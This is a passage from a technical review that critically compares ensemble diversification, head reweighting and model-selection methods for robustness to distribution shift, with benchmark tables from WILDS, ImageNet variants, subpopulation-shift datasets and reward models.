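A single D-BAT model gained 0.7 points with unlabelled photographs, which is less than the variation between runs, and gained nothing with artworks. Benoit and colleagues later found an average gain of about 2 points on the same task across eight pretrained networks.

ERM does not use unlabelled images, yet its single-model score is 1.3 points higher in the second ERM row than in the first, perhaps because the two experiments divided the photographs differently. This difference is almost twice as large as D-BAT's best single-model gain, so a gain that small may not mean much.

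The number of classes may help explain why D-BAT helped so much less here than on Camelyon17. When there are only two classes, a model that disagrees with a wrong prediction must be right. Office-Home has 65 classes, so only one of the 64 alternatives to a wrong prediction is correct. If the first model labels a kettle as a lamp, the second can satisfy the agreement loss by labelling it as a bicycle, because the loss doesn't favour the correct class over other alternatives. Any benefit has to come from what the network has learned about kettles from the labelled pictures. The same problem would arise with iWildCam's 182 species and FMoW's 62 kinds of land use, for which neither original paper reports results.

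### Several adapted copies of one model

More recent work applies diversification while the model is in use. In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts some of its weights as unlabelled test images arrive, usually to make its predictions more confident. The standard measure of confidence is entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* that this goal leaves the model underspecified, because many different adjustments lower entropy equally well.

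They demonstrated the problem by running DeYO, an existing adaptation method, five times on images with a zoom blur. Only the random seed changed.

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The entropies are almost identical, but the accuracies differ by up to 12 points. Entropy would also be a poor selection rule here, since the run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%, below the average of 38.4%.

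Shamsi and colleagues instead adapt three copies of the model at once. The copies share all their weights except those in the normalisation layers, and an extra term in the loss keeps them apart. One version of this term rewards different predictions. Another discourages the copies from responding to the same changes in the input, much like the earlier input-gradient methods. Two of the researchers behind those methods also worked on this study. As printed, the formula for the gradient version has the wrong sign and would reward similar responses, but the intention is clear from the description. The final prediction combines the outputs of all three copies. The method uses no target labels and has no selection step, so it covers only the first half of diversify-then-select.

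The main tests use ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The table shows average accuracy over the 15 kinds of corruption at their highest severity. It also separates the effect of having three copies from the effect of keeping them apart with the gradient term.

| Test | No adaptation | DeYO, one model | Three copies | Three copies with gradient term |
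|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, one image at a time | 29.9 | 60.6 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-50, changing mix of classes | 30.6 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 43.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from adaptation. With the vision transformer, DeYO roughly doubled accuracy by adjusting only the normalisation layers. Using three copies added 1.6 points, and the diversity term added another point. Also adapting on flipped versions of each image raised accuracy to 64.7%, a larger gain than the diversity term produced. Three copies need about three times as much computation at prediction time.

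With ResNet-50, plain copies made almost no difference and the diversity term added 1.5 points. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from a single corruption, fog. The unadapted network recognised 33.6% of the foggy images, but adaptation with one model reduced this to 1.0%, and three plain copies did little better. The diversity term raised accuracy to 15.8%, still less than half the unadapted network's accuracy. In this case, diversity mainly limited the damage from a failed adaptation rather than discovering a feature that ordinary training had missed.

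Shamsi and colleagues also evaluated the method on ImageNet-R and on VisDA-2021, a domain-adaptation benchmark. Both involve broader changes than artificial corruption. The method still combines its three copies into one prediction, so accuracy on either benchmark measures the combined prediction, not whether a user could have picked out the best copy.

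## Results when a few target labels choose or reweight the heads

When a developer can label a few examples from the new setting, HyRe (hypothesis reweighting) keeps all the heads and gives more weight to those that make fewer mistakes on those examples. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested it on Camelyon17, CivilComments, Amazon, FMoW and iWildCam in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024; revised as *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2026). They found a gain over the uniform ensemble only on Camelyon17. Two of these researchers had earlier developed DivDis.

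### Weighting heads by their mistakes

HyRe trains 100 heads on a shared network. Each head's output is the sum of a part that learns and a small random network that never changes:

$$f_k(x) = g_k(x) + r_k(x)$$

Every head has to fit the source labels, so on source inputs the trained part $g_k$ learns to cancel out the random part $r_k$. Training doesn't force this cancellation on unfamiliar inputs, where the leftover randomness can make the heads differ. The heads add few parameters to a large network. In a language model with two billion parameters, 100 heads increased the parameter count by 0.03%.

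Suppose that head $k$ makes $M_k$ mistakes on the labelled target examples. Its weight is then

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-M_k}}{\sum_j e^{-M_j}}$$

and the final prediction is the weighted average $\sum_k w_k f_k(x)$. With no labels, all weights are equal and HyRe is a uniform ensemble.

This example uses three heads and eight labelled photographs of cows and camels. One head classifies by the animal, one by the background, and one by a mixture of the two. The last column shows the probability each head assigns to "cow" for a new photograph of a cow on sand.

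| Head | Mistakes | $e^{-M}$ | Weight | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 0.368 | 0.844 | 0.9 |
| Background | 3 | 0.050 | 0.114 | 0.1 |
| Mixture | 4 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.2 |

The uniform ensemble gives "cow" a probability of 0.40 and misclassifies the animal. The reweighted ensemble gives "cow" 0.78. DivDis would keep only the animal head, which gives "cow" 0.90.

The relative weights of two heads depend only on the difference in their number of mistakes, and each extra mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7. This makes HyRe more cautious than selecting the single best head. If 99 out of 100 heads are tied, the remaining head must make at least five fewer mistakes than each of them to hold more than half of the total weight. With 32 random labels, a head that is five percentage points more accurate than another makes 1.6 fewer mistakes on average, which gives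 it about five times the weight.

By default, HyRe uses 32 labels and chooses the inputs one at a time by a criterion called BALD:

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(x)\Big) - \sum_k w_k H\big(f_k(x)\big)$$

Here $H$ is entropy. The score is highest when each head's prediction is confident but the predictions differ, so HyRe, like DivDis, uses its labels on inputs where the heads disagree.

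Counting mistakes ignores how confident each head was, but it limits the damage from a single bad example. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can reduce a head's weight to almost zero. On a test of whether a language model should refuse a request, HyRe with ten labels reached 71.3% accuracy when it counted mistakes and 62.3% when it used cross-entropy.

### A gain on Camelyon17 that may be noise

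The table shows accuracy at the fifth hospital, with the spread between runs in brackets. Fish and LISA are training methods that use annotations of each patch's hospital. Fish favours updates that help several hospitals at once, and LISA trains on blends of selected pairs of images.

| Method | Accuracy | Uses hospital annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 68.4 (7.3) | yes |
| ERM | 70.3 (6.4) | no |
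| Uniform ensemble | 71.5 (3.4) | no |
| Input-gradient diversity (2021 method) | 73.6 (3.7) | no |
| Fish | 74.7 (7.1) | yes |
| HyRe | 75.2 (5.3) | no |
| LISA | 77.1 (6.9) | yes |

Reweighting added 3.7 points to the uniform ensemble, but the spreads overlap. Even if each figure were the average of ten independent runs, the difference would be slightly less than two standard errors. The spread grew from 3.4 to 5.3 points, so reweighting probably helped some runs much more than others. Comparing each ensemble with itself before and after reweighting would be a more sensitive test, because it would remove the variation in the ensembles' initial performance.

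HyRe is also the only one of these methods designed to use labels from the test hospital at prediction time, an advantage the table does not show. It still scored well below augmented ERM (82.0%), which used no such labels, and DivDis (90.4%), which also trained on unlabelled patches.

Lee, Williams and colleagues compared reweighting the heads with using the same labels to fine-tune the network, at 4, 8, 16 and 32 labelled patches. Reweighting was better with 4 and 8, and fine-tuning overtook it somewhere between 8 and 32. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice on this dataset at HyRe's default of 32 labels.

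Reweighting still has the practical advantage of needing only one pass of the labelled images through the network and no further training. The paper also suggests using it for medical models that a regulator has approved, where any change to the parameters would require new certification. But a regulator might object to reweighting the heads, since this changes the model's diagnoses too.

### No gain on the other four datasets

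The results for the other datasets are in a table late in the paper's appendix. They use each dataset's official WILDS score.

| Dataset | ERM | Uniform ensemble | HyRe | Group DRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 58.1 (2.2) | 58.1 (0.2) | 70.0 (2.0) | 72.9 (1.0) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 54.2 (0.6) | 54.2 (0.6) | 53.3 (0.0) | 54.7 (0.0) |
| FMoW | 31.3 (0.2) | 32.8 (0.4) | 32.8 (0.4) | 31.1 (1.7) | 35.5 (0.8) |
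| iWildCam | 30.8 (1.3) | 30.9 (0.8) | 31.0 (0.8) | 23.8 (2.0) | none |

Reweighting changed the iWildCam score by 0.1 and left the other three scores unchanged. On CivilComments, where group annotations are available for training, Group DRO was almost 12 points better than HyRe.

Surprisingly, the scores stayed exactly the same, probably because the heads gave nearly the same answers on most target inputs, so the weighting hardly mattered. If each head had made its own mistakes on 40% of inputs, their mistake counts over 32 labels would have varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8. A difference of that size gives one head 16 times the weight of another, which would have changed many predictions and moved the scores.

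The scoring may also have hidden some benefit. HyRe normally favours heads with high average accuracy, whereas these datasets are scored mainly on rare species or the worst-served groups and users. With 32 labels, most of iWildCam's 182 species have no labelled example, so the mistake counts contain no information about them. On CivilComments, 32 labels provide only a few examples for each of the 16 overlapping groups.

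### Two explanations for the missing gains

HyRe worked better on reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The training data for these models combine the judgements of many people with different tastes, so several heads can each represent a reasonable point of view. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested three such models on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests, and labelled up to ten examples for each test. They also report scores for two oracles, which use the test labels to find the best single head and the best possible weights.

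| Reward model | Original model | Uniform ensemble | HyRe, 10 labels | Best head | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.2 |

For all three models, at least one head was clearly better than the uniform ensemble, and ten target labels were enough to get part of that benefit. The heads of a two-billion-parameter model also differed a lot. A typical head disagreed with the ensemble on 19% of examples, and the accuracy gap between the best and worst heads averaged 73 points across tests.

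The paper offers two explanations for why the four WILDS datasets showed nothing similar. The discussion suggests that these shifts are "structural rather than preference-based", so the heads may not cover the right behaviour. For example, if no head can recognise a species from an unusual angle, reweighting the heads will not add that ability. The appendix suggests instead that some naturally shifted data are no more ambiguous to the model than the source data. The heads would then agree about as much on the new images as on the old ones, so choosing among them would make little difference.

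If the heads lack the right behaviour, a better way of diversifying them might produce it. If instead the source data already determine most of the heads' predictions, diversification can change little, and a developer would do better to improve the network or its training data.

Two measurements would help to tell them apart. The first is how often the heads disagree on target inputs compared with held-out source inputs. If the rate is no higher on the target, that supports the second explanation. If it is clearly higher, the second measurement is the score with the best possible weights, found using all the test labels. If even those weights barely improve on the uniform ensemble, no weighting of the heads produces the right behaviour. If they improve on it substantially, neither explanation is correct, and the problem was that selection with 32 labels failed to find the good heads. The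 WILDS table includes neither disagreement rates nor oracle scores.

Another result in the table favours the first explanation, at least for FMoW. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, has a worst-region accuracy of 42.8%, ten points above HyRe. A better last layer was therefore possible for DFR's network, but its features and data may have differed from HyRe's.

Even if HyRe's heads rarely disagreed, the source data might still allow other answers. HyRe relies on fixed random networks to make its heads differ, and the paper acknowledges that this is not guaranteed in general. Unlike HyRe, DivDis has a loss term that rewards disagreement and trains on unlabelled target inputs, so it might find differences on these datasets that HyRe's heads missed. HyRe's null results therefore do not directly test DivDis.

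Lee, Williams and colleagues deliberately left out a term that explicitly pushes the heads to disagree, because in their early experiments this pressure often outweighed the source labels and produced heads that were diverse but inaccurate. That is a reason to doubt that DivDis would do better on these four datasets, but a direct comparison on the same networks would be much stronger evidence.

### Building a new head from diverse features

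Weights on existing heads can only mix what those heads have learned. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, use target labels to train a new head on a small set of diverse features. Their method starts from a fixed pretrained network that turns each image into a list of $D$ numbers, $z(x)$. From the source data, it learns $d$ directions in that space one after another. Each direction must predict the source label as well as possible while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones:

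$$v_i = \arg\min_v \; L_S(v \cdot z(x), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \perp v_1, \dots, v_{i-1}$$

A linear classifier then learns from the target labels how to combine the $d$ directions. In the cow example, the first direction might represent the background and the second the animal. A few labelled photographs of cows on sand would lead the classifier to give more weight to the second.

The number of directions involves a trade-off. If $w_T$ is the best linear classifier for the target and there are $M$ target labels, the extra error is bounded, up to constants, by

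$$\| (I - \Pi_d)\, w_T \| \; + \; \frac{\sqrt{d} + B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\Pi_d$ projects onto the $d$ directions, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term measures how much of the right classifier the chosen directions leave out. The second is the cost of learning from few labels. Going from 1,024 directions to 16 makes the $\sqrt{d}$ part eight times smaller, but this helps only if those 16 directions still contain what the target needs. Larger shifts need more directions and therefore more labels.

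The method's FMoW test used only images from Africa. The table gives accuracy with standard errors. The label totals are based on the assumption that all 62 categories are present.

| Method | 1 label per category (62) | 2 (124) | 5 (310) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 16.3 (0.7) | 23.6 (0.6) | 33.3 (0.6) |
| Linear classifier on all features | 17.5 (0.8) | 24.0 (0.6) | 35.1 (0.6) |
| Project and Probe | 20.2 (0.9) | 28.7 (1.1) | 37.2 (0.8) |

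Using diverse directions improved on the ordinary linear classifier by two to five points. But the table doesn't include a model trained only on source labels, and Project and Probe may compare less favourably with one. The original WILDS version of ERM scored 32.3% in its worst region with no target labels, well above Project and Probe's scores with 62 or 124 target labels. A fine-tuned, mid-sized CLIP network later reached 39.4%, above Project and Probe's score with 310. These comparisons are rough because the networks and test images differ, but they suggest that a head trained on a few target labels can easily be worse than one trained on many source labels.

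On Camelyon17, with 2 to 128 target labels per class, Chen and colleagues' method matched or outperformed random directions, a linear classifier on all features, and input-gradient diversity. They also used a separate labelled target set to choose among 54 combinations of learning rate, regularisation and number of directions, and to decide when to stop training, so the real number of labels was higher.

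### Choosing among ordinary training checkpoints

Selection can be useful even without diversified heads, because ordinary training runs also produce models that differ on the target. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) trained models on WILDS with ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, and saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out source data was less accurate on the target than the best checkpoint by 9.8 points on iWildCam and 4.3 on Camelyon17. The gap was only 0.8 points on FMoW and 0.1 on Amazon, so even perfect selection would have added almost nothing on those two datasets.

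Their own selection method, CODA, estimates a confusion matrix for each candidate, which records how often the candidate gives each answer for each true class. The first estimates treat the combined prediction of all candidates as the truth. CODA turns the matrices into a probability $P_{\text{best}}$ that each candidate is the most accurate, and asks for the label that it expects to reduce the uncertainty about the winner most:

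$$\text{gain}(x) = H(P_{\text{best}}) - \sum_c \hat\pi(c \mid x)\, H(P_{\text{best}}^{c})$$

Here $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the estimated chance that the true label is $c$, and $P_{\text{best}}^{c}$ denotes the updated probabilities if the true label is $c$. After each answer, CODA updates the matrices and repeats the calculation.

The table shows the accuracy lost with 50 target labels, in percentage points. "Most uncertain" means labelling the inputs on which the candidates' average prediction is least certain.

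| Dataset | Candidates | Source validation | 50 random labels | 50 most uncertain | 50 chosen by CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 48 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 40 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| FMoW | 240 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| CivilComments | 20 | none | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

On iWildCam and Camelyon17, 50 random target labels recovered most of the accuracy lost by relying on source data. On FMoW, the labels made the choice slightly worse, because 50 are too few to reliably distinguish 240 candidates when many are about equally good.

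The Camelyon17 row suggests a risk for DivDis, which also evaluates its heads on the most disputed inputs. Labelling the most uncertain patches lost three points more than labelling random ones, and going from 50 to 100 labels reduced the loss only from 3.5 to 3.3. More labels do not help much if they too come from unusual patches. On CivilComments, the same rule found the best candidate every time, so how well disputed inputs work for choosing a candidate depends on the dataset.

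CODA did badly on CivilComments because its initial estimate of the split between toxic and harmless comments was too even. The most accurate candidate was right on 98% of the majority class but only 54% of the minority class. Kay and colleagues measured average accuracy, so this candidate counts as the best choice, but it would do much worse on the official worst-group score. A developer who cares about the worst-served group has to select by accuracy on that group, which requires labelled examples from it.

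On iWildCam, choosing among 48 checkpoints changed accuracy by up to ten points, while HyRe's reweighting of 100 heads barely changed macro F1 (by 0.1). These are different metrics, but the contrast suggests that target labels can help on this dataset when the candidates differ substantially.

### Selection without target labels

If no expert is available, a developer has to judge the candidates by their predictions alone. EnsV, a method that Kay and colleagues tested alongside CODA, averages all the candidates' predictions and picks the candidate that agrees with the average most often. It lost only 0.9 points on iWildCam, as little as CODA with 50 labels. Consensus was a poor guide to the best model at Camelyon17's new hospital, where EnsV lost 13.1 points, three times as much as source validation, and CODA's starting estimates, which also rely on consensus, lost 11.3. Consensus suits DivDis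 or D-BAT with two heads even less, since each method trains the heads to disagree and two disagreeing heads have no majority.

Another option is to use the more confident model. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces COSMOS, which does this separately for different parts of the target data. COSMOS first adjusts each model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out source data. It then groups the target data into clusters of about 50 inputs and uses the model with the highest average confidence in each cluster. It can therefore use one model for cows on grass and another for cows on sand.

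Chen and colleagues combined ERM with LISA and JTT, two training methods that are more robust than ERM, and tested the combination on various mixtures of common and rare groups. The table gives average accuracy.

| Dataset | Best single model | Uniform ensemble | COSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7 | 90.4 | 91.7 |
| CelebA | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.0 |
| MetaShift | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 81.4 | 82.0 | 81.6 |

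COSMOS gained about a point on the three image datasets but not on the text dataset, where the clusters did not match the groups. All four datasets involve subpopulation shift, and none comes from WILDS.

Confidence is less useful for choosing between heads when animal and background are completely correlated in the source data. Given a cow on sand, the background head would predict "camel" as confidently as the animal head would predict "cow". Adjusting confidence on source data cannot reveal the problem, because both heads classify that data correctly. COSMOS also gains nothing when the models are alike, as HyRe's heads may well have been on four of its five datasets.

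## Results when diverse heads are averaged and not selected

A developer who cannot choose among the heads can average all their predictions instead. HyRe's uniform ensembles gained only 0.1 to 2.1 points over ERM on five WILDS datasets, but their heads probably agreed on most inputs. Two other methods, Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (DPE) and Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), train models to differ and then average them. On some variants of ImageNet, the average beat the best single model. On CivilComments and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, averaging added little or nothing to a well-trained ERM model.

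### Fifteen prototype classifiers on one network

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, start from a network trained with ERM. They freeze it, so that it turns each input $x$ into a fixed list of $d$ numbers, $f(x)$, and replace its last layer with prototype classifiers. A prototype is a point in the space of these features that stands for one class. The classifier favours the class whose prototype is nearest:

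$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-D(f(x),\, p^{(y)})}}{\sum_k e^{-D(f(x),\, p^{(k)})}}$$

Here $p^{(k)}$ is the prototype of class $k$, and $D$ is a learned factor times the distance between the two vectors after both are scaled to length one.

DPE trains 15 of these classifiers, one after another. Each learns from a different random subset of the labelled data, with equal numbers from every class. Each new classifier also pays a penalty if its prototypes resemble the earlier ones. For the $n$-th classifier, the penalty is

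$$\alpha \sum_k \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\big| p_i^{(k)} \cdot p_j^{(k)} \big|}{n\, d}$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the classifiers trained so far. It is zero when all the prototypes of a class are at right angles to one another. One cow prototype might then settle near cows on grass and another near cows on sand. The final prediction is the average of the 15 classifiers' probabilities.

DPE needs no unlabelled target data, but it uses far more labels than DivDis or HyRe. To and colleagues trained the prototypes on each benchmark's validation set (24,278 comments for CivilComments and 22,280 X-rays for CheXpert). ERM uses those labels only for tuning, so part of any gain over ERM may come from the extra training data.

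### Worst-group accuracy without group labels

The nine test datasets come from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a large comparison of methods for subpopulation shift. Four of them are new here:

- CheXpert asks whether a chest X-ray shows any disease, and its groups combine race, sex and diagnosis.
- ImageNetBG tests whether a model still recognises objects when their backgrounds change.
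- NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light.
- Living17 has 17 kinds of living thing, and the test images show subtypes that are absent from training.

To and colleagues tested DPE on two ERM networks. The weaker one follows the training recipe of Yang and colleagues. The stronger one trains for longer and, for images, with more augmentation. The table gives worst-group accuracy when DPE is trained without group labels.

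| Dataset | Classes | Weaker network: ERM | DPE | Stronger network: ERM | DPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 2 | 63.2 | 69.9 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| CheXpert | 2 | 41.7 | none | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 69.1 | 91.0 | 77.9 | 94.1 |
| CelebA | 2 | 57.6 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
| MetaShift | 2 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 70.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 9 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
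| Living17 | 17 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 63.0 |
| NICO++ | 60 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

On CivilComments, DPE gained 6.7 points with the weaker network and lost half a point, less than the variation between runs, with the stronger one. Better ERM training gained almost as much as DPE had with the weaker network. The other methods that To and colleagues list for this setting did no better. RWY, which balances the classes, scored 67.5%, and AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that ERM gets wrong, scored 68.7%. On ImageNetBG, DPE also gained less with the stronger network (1.7 points) than with the weaker one (11.1 points).

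On CheXpert, DPE's worst-group accuracy is only 1.2 points above that of the stronger ERM model but 35 points above that of the weaker one. Better features are unlikely to explain the 34-point gap between the two ERM models, because the stronger one is less accurate on average (79.4% against 88.6%). CheXpert's classes are uneven, and a model can raise its average accuracy by favouring the common class at the expense of the rare one. CRT, which keeps the ERM features and retrains only the last layer on class-balanced data, scored 79.1% on average and 74.0% in the worst group, almost the same as the stronger ERM model. The stronger model therefore probably balances the classes differently, although To and colleagues mention only longer training and augmentation.

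The gain on NICO++ is large with both networks, but it may depend on very few images. Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test images for each combination of object and context, and some combinations have fewer. Several methods score exactly 33.3% with no variation between runs, and DPE scores exactly 50.0%, which suggests that the worst group is tiny. If it has six images, the whole gain is one more correct answer. NICO++ is also a weaker test of unseen combinations for DPE than for ERM, because Yang and colleagues removed the rare combinations from the training set but kept them in the validation set, on which DPE trains its prototypes. However, DFR also retrains on validation data and reached only 38.0% with the weaker network, so access to these images is not enough by itself to produce DPE's score.

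Living17 is better evidence. Its worst group is the class with the lowest accuracy of the 17. Each class has about 100 test images, so the gain of 9.7 points is about ten images. The training and validation sets are an exact nine-to-one split, so the validation images probably show the same subtypes as the training images. However, the size of the gain depends on a temperature setting. Worst-class accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 63.0% across four temperatures, and the headline figure is the highest of these.

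Even the runs without group labels may have used some group information, because To and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When groups are unknown, Yang and colleagues use worst-class accuracy instead, a simple rule they found surprisingly effective. To and colleagues do not make clear whether they used it for the runs without group labels.

### Comparison with group-robust methods

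With group labels for the validation set, DPE can train each classifier on a subset with equal numbers of examples from every group. DFR uses the same labels to balance its retraining data. Group DRO and group reweighting, which gives rare groups more weight in the average loss, also need group labels for the full training set. The table compares worst-group accuracy on the two datasets where DPE added least.

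| Method | Group labels needed | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, weaker network | none | 63.2 | 41.7 |
| ERM, stronger network | none | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| CRT, weaker network | validation, for tuning | 68.5 | 74.0 |
| DFR, weaker network | validation | 66.5 | 75.4 |
| DFR, from its own paper | validation | 70.1 | none |
| DPE, weaker network | validation | 71.5 | none |
| DPE, stronger network | validation | 70.8 | 76.0 |
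| Group DRO | training and validation | 70.0 | none |
| Group reweighting | training and validation | 72.0 | none |

Group reweighting has the highest score on CivilComments, but its results vary by 1.9 points between runs, and Group DRO's vary by 2.0. None of the top five methods is clearly better than the others. DPE has the advantage of reaching this level without group labels for the training set.

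The Group DRO figure is also not strictly comparable with DPE's. It matches the original WILDS score, including the spread. WILDS has 448,000 comments, while the version Yang and colleagues use has 244,436.

On CheXpert, all the methods that rebalance the data score within three points of one another, and the stronger ERM model is in the same range. DPE did no better there with group labels (76.0%) than without them (76.8%).

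Group labels helped much more on other datasets, raising DPE's score from 83.6% to 91.7% on MetaShift and from 84.6% to 90.3% on CelebA. Group DRO scored 88.9% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, DPE scored 75.3% and Group DRO scored 77.7%.

To and colleagues say that DPE improves fairness without sacrificing accuracy, but their results for average accuracy are mixed. With the stronger network and group labels, average accuracy rose from 92.1% to 96.0% on Waterbirds but fell from 94.0% to 91.9% on CelebA and from 83.3% to 81.6% on CivilComments.

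### How much of DPE's gain comes from diversity

To and colleagues separated the two sources of diversity by training ensembles of increasing size in three ways, all with group labels. When every classifier learned from the same subset, worst-group accuracy rose at first and soon levelled off. Giving each classifier its own random subset led to further gains, and adding the similarity penalty gave the best results. Changing the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, fiftyfold moved worst-group accuracy by no more than 1.3 points on Waterbirds, MetaShift and Living17.

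A second experiment suggests that all of these effects together are modest. To and colleagues measured how much using more than one prototype per class improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CheXpert. The average improvement over a single prototype was 2.4% with five prototypes and 3.7% with 15, 25 or 40. These are relative changes, so 3.7% is about three percentage points at DPE's level of accuracy. DPE's total gain over the stronger ERM model on the same four datasets averages about 11 points, so roughly three-quarters of it comes with the first prototype, before there is anything to diversify. That portion must come from retraining on balanced held-out data or from classifying by distance.

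For comparison with a simpler ensemble, To and colleagues gave the same features and balanced data to a vote among three standard classifiers: logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine. The vote's worst-group accuracy was 92.1% on Waterbirds and 89.6% on CelebA, compared with 94.1% and 90.3% for DPE. Balanced data evidently accounted for most of the performance on these two datasets. On Living17, the vote reached only 47.0%, while DPE reached 63.0%. Ensembles of ordinary linear classifiers also did worse than prototypes on Living17 and ImageNetBG, so the type of classifier matters when the test images show new subtypes or backgrounds.

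### Disagreement on hard training images

DivDis and D-BAT need unlabelled images on which the models can disagree. Rubinstein and colleagues designed SED to do without them. It uses D-BAT's agreement loss, but applies it to the labelled training images and gives more weight to the ones that the ensemble finds hard. If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's classification loss on image $n$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the current batch, the weight is

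$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}$$

Early in training, when the average loss might be 4, even an image with a loss of 8 has a weight of only 0.5. Late in training, when the average might be 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8 and an image with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4. So the models learn the task first and then diverge on difficult or ambiguous images. For one test picture drawn in a comic style, for example, some models predicted "cowboy hat" and others "comic book".

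To save time, SED picks two models at random for each batch and makes only that pair disagree. With five models, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53. The models share a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and only their last two layers differ.

The next table compares the averaged predictions of diverse heads with those of plain ensembles, whose models differ only in their random seeds, and ensembles with varied training settings. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because ResNet, an earlier kind of network, misclassifies them.

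| Ensemble | Models | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 38.5 |
| Plain | 5 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| Varied settings | 5 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 | 39.0 |
| SED | 5 | 85.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 40.7 |
| Plain | 50 | 85.5 | 38.8 | 45.8 | 38.5 |
| Varied settings | 50 | 85.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
| SED | 50 | 83.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 39.3 |

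With five models, SED beat a plain ensemble of the same size by about two to three points on the shifted images, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. With 50 models, the gain grew to 11.8 points on ImageNet-A and 8.0 on ImageNet-R, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two points.

Researchers disagree about why ensembles help under distribution shift. According to the review in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that an ensemble's accuracy on shifted data mainly follows its accuracy on source data. The 50 SED models are a counterexample, since they are worse on ordinary ImageNet but much better on two of its variants. The review also describes finding a general way to make models diverse as an open problem, and two further experiments with SED support that view.

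Rubinstein and colleagues varied how many of the five models had to disagree in each batch. The averaged models' accuracy on ImageNet-A fell as that number rose, from 42.4% with two models to 41.4% with three, 40.3% with four and 37.6% with all five. Only the five-model setting scored below the plain ensemble, which reached 39.9%. Rubinstein and colleagues also noticed that choosing models at random sometimes creates diversity without any disagreement term. The reported accuracies do not separate that effect from the effect of the disagreement term.

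The second experiment used ResNet-18, a smaller network, instead of the transformer, and the gain vanished. SED and a plain ensemble both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R and were within 0.1 points on ImageNet-A and on corrupted images. The fact that only the last layer was trainable is unlikely to be the reason, because training one layer of the transformer worked as well as training two. The smaller network's frozen features may offer fewer useful alternatives.

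### When averaging beats selection

Rubinstein and colleagues also compared averaging with oracle selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy with four models for Waterbirds and average accuracy with five models for ImageNet-A.

| Training method | Waterbirds: best model | Waterbirds: average | ImageNet-A: best model | ImageNet-A: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.5 | 72.0 | 37.9 | 39.9 |
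| DivDis | 87.2 | 78.3 | 35.8 | 36.3 |
| D-BAT's loss | 78.3 | 78.3 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| SED | 83.5 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 43.0 |

Selection was at least as good as averaging for every method on Waterbirds, but averaging was better for every method on ImageNet-A. Averaging 50 SED models gave 50.6% on ImageNet-A, while the best single model scored only 39.0%, so selecting a single model could not have matched averaging there, even with unlimited target labels.

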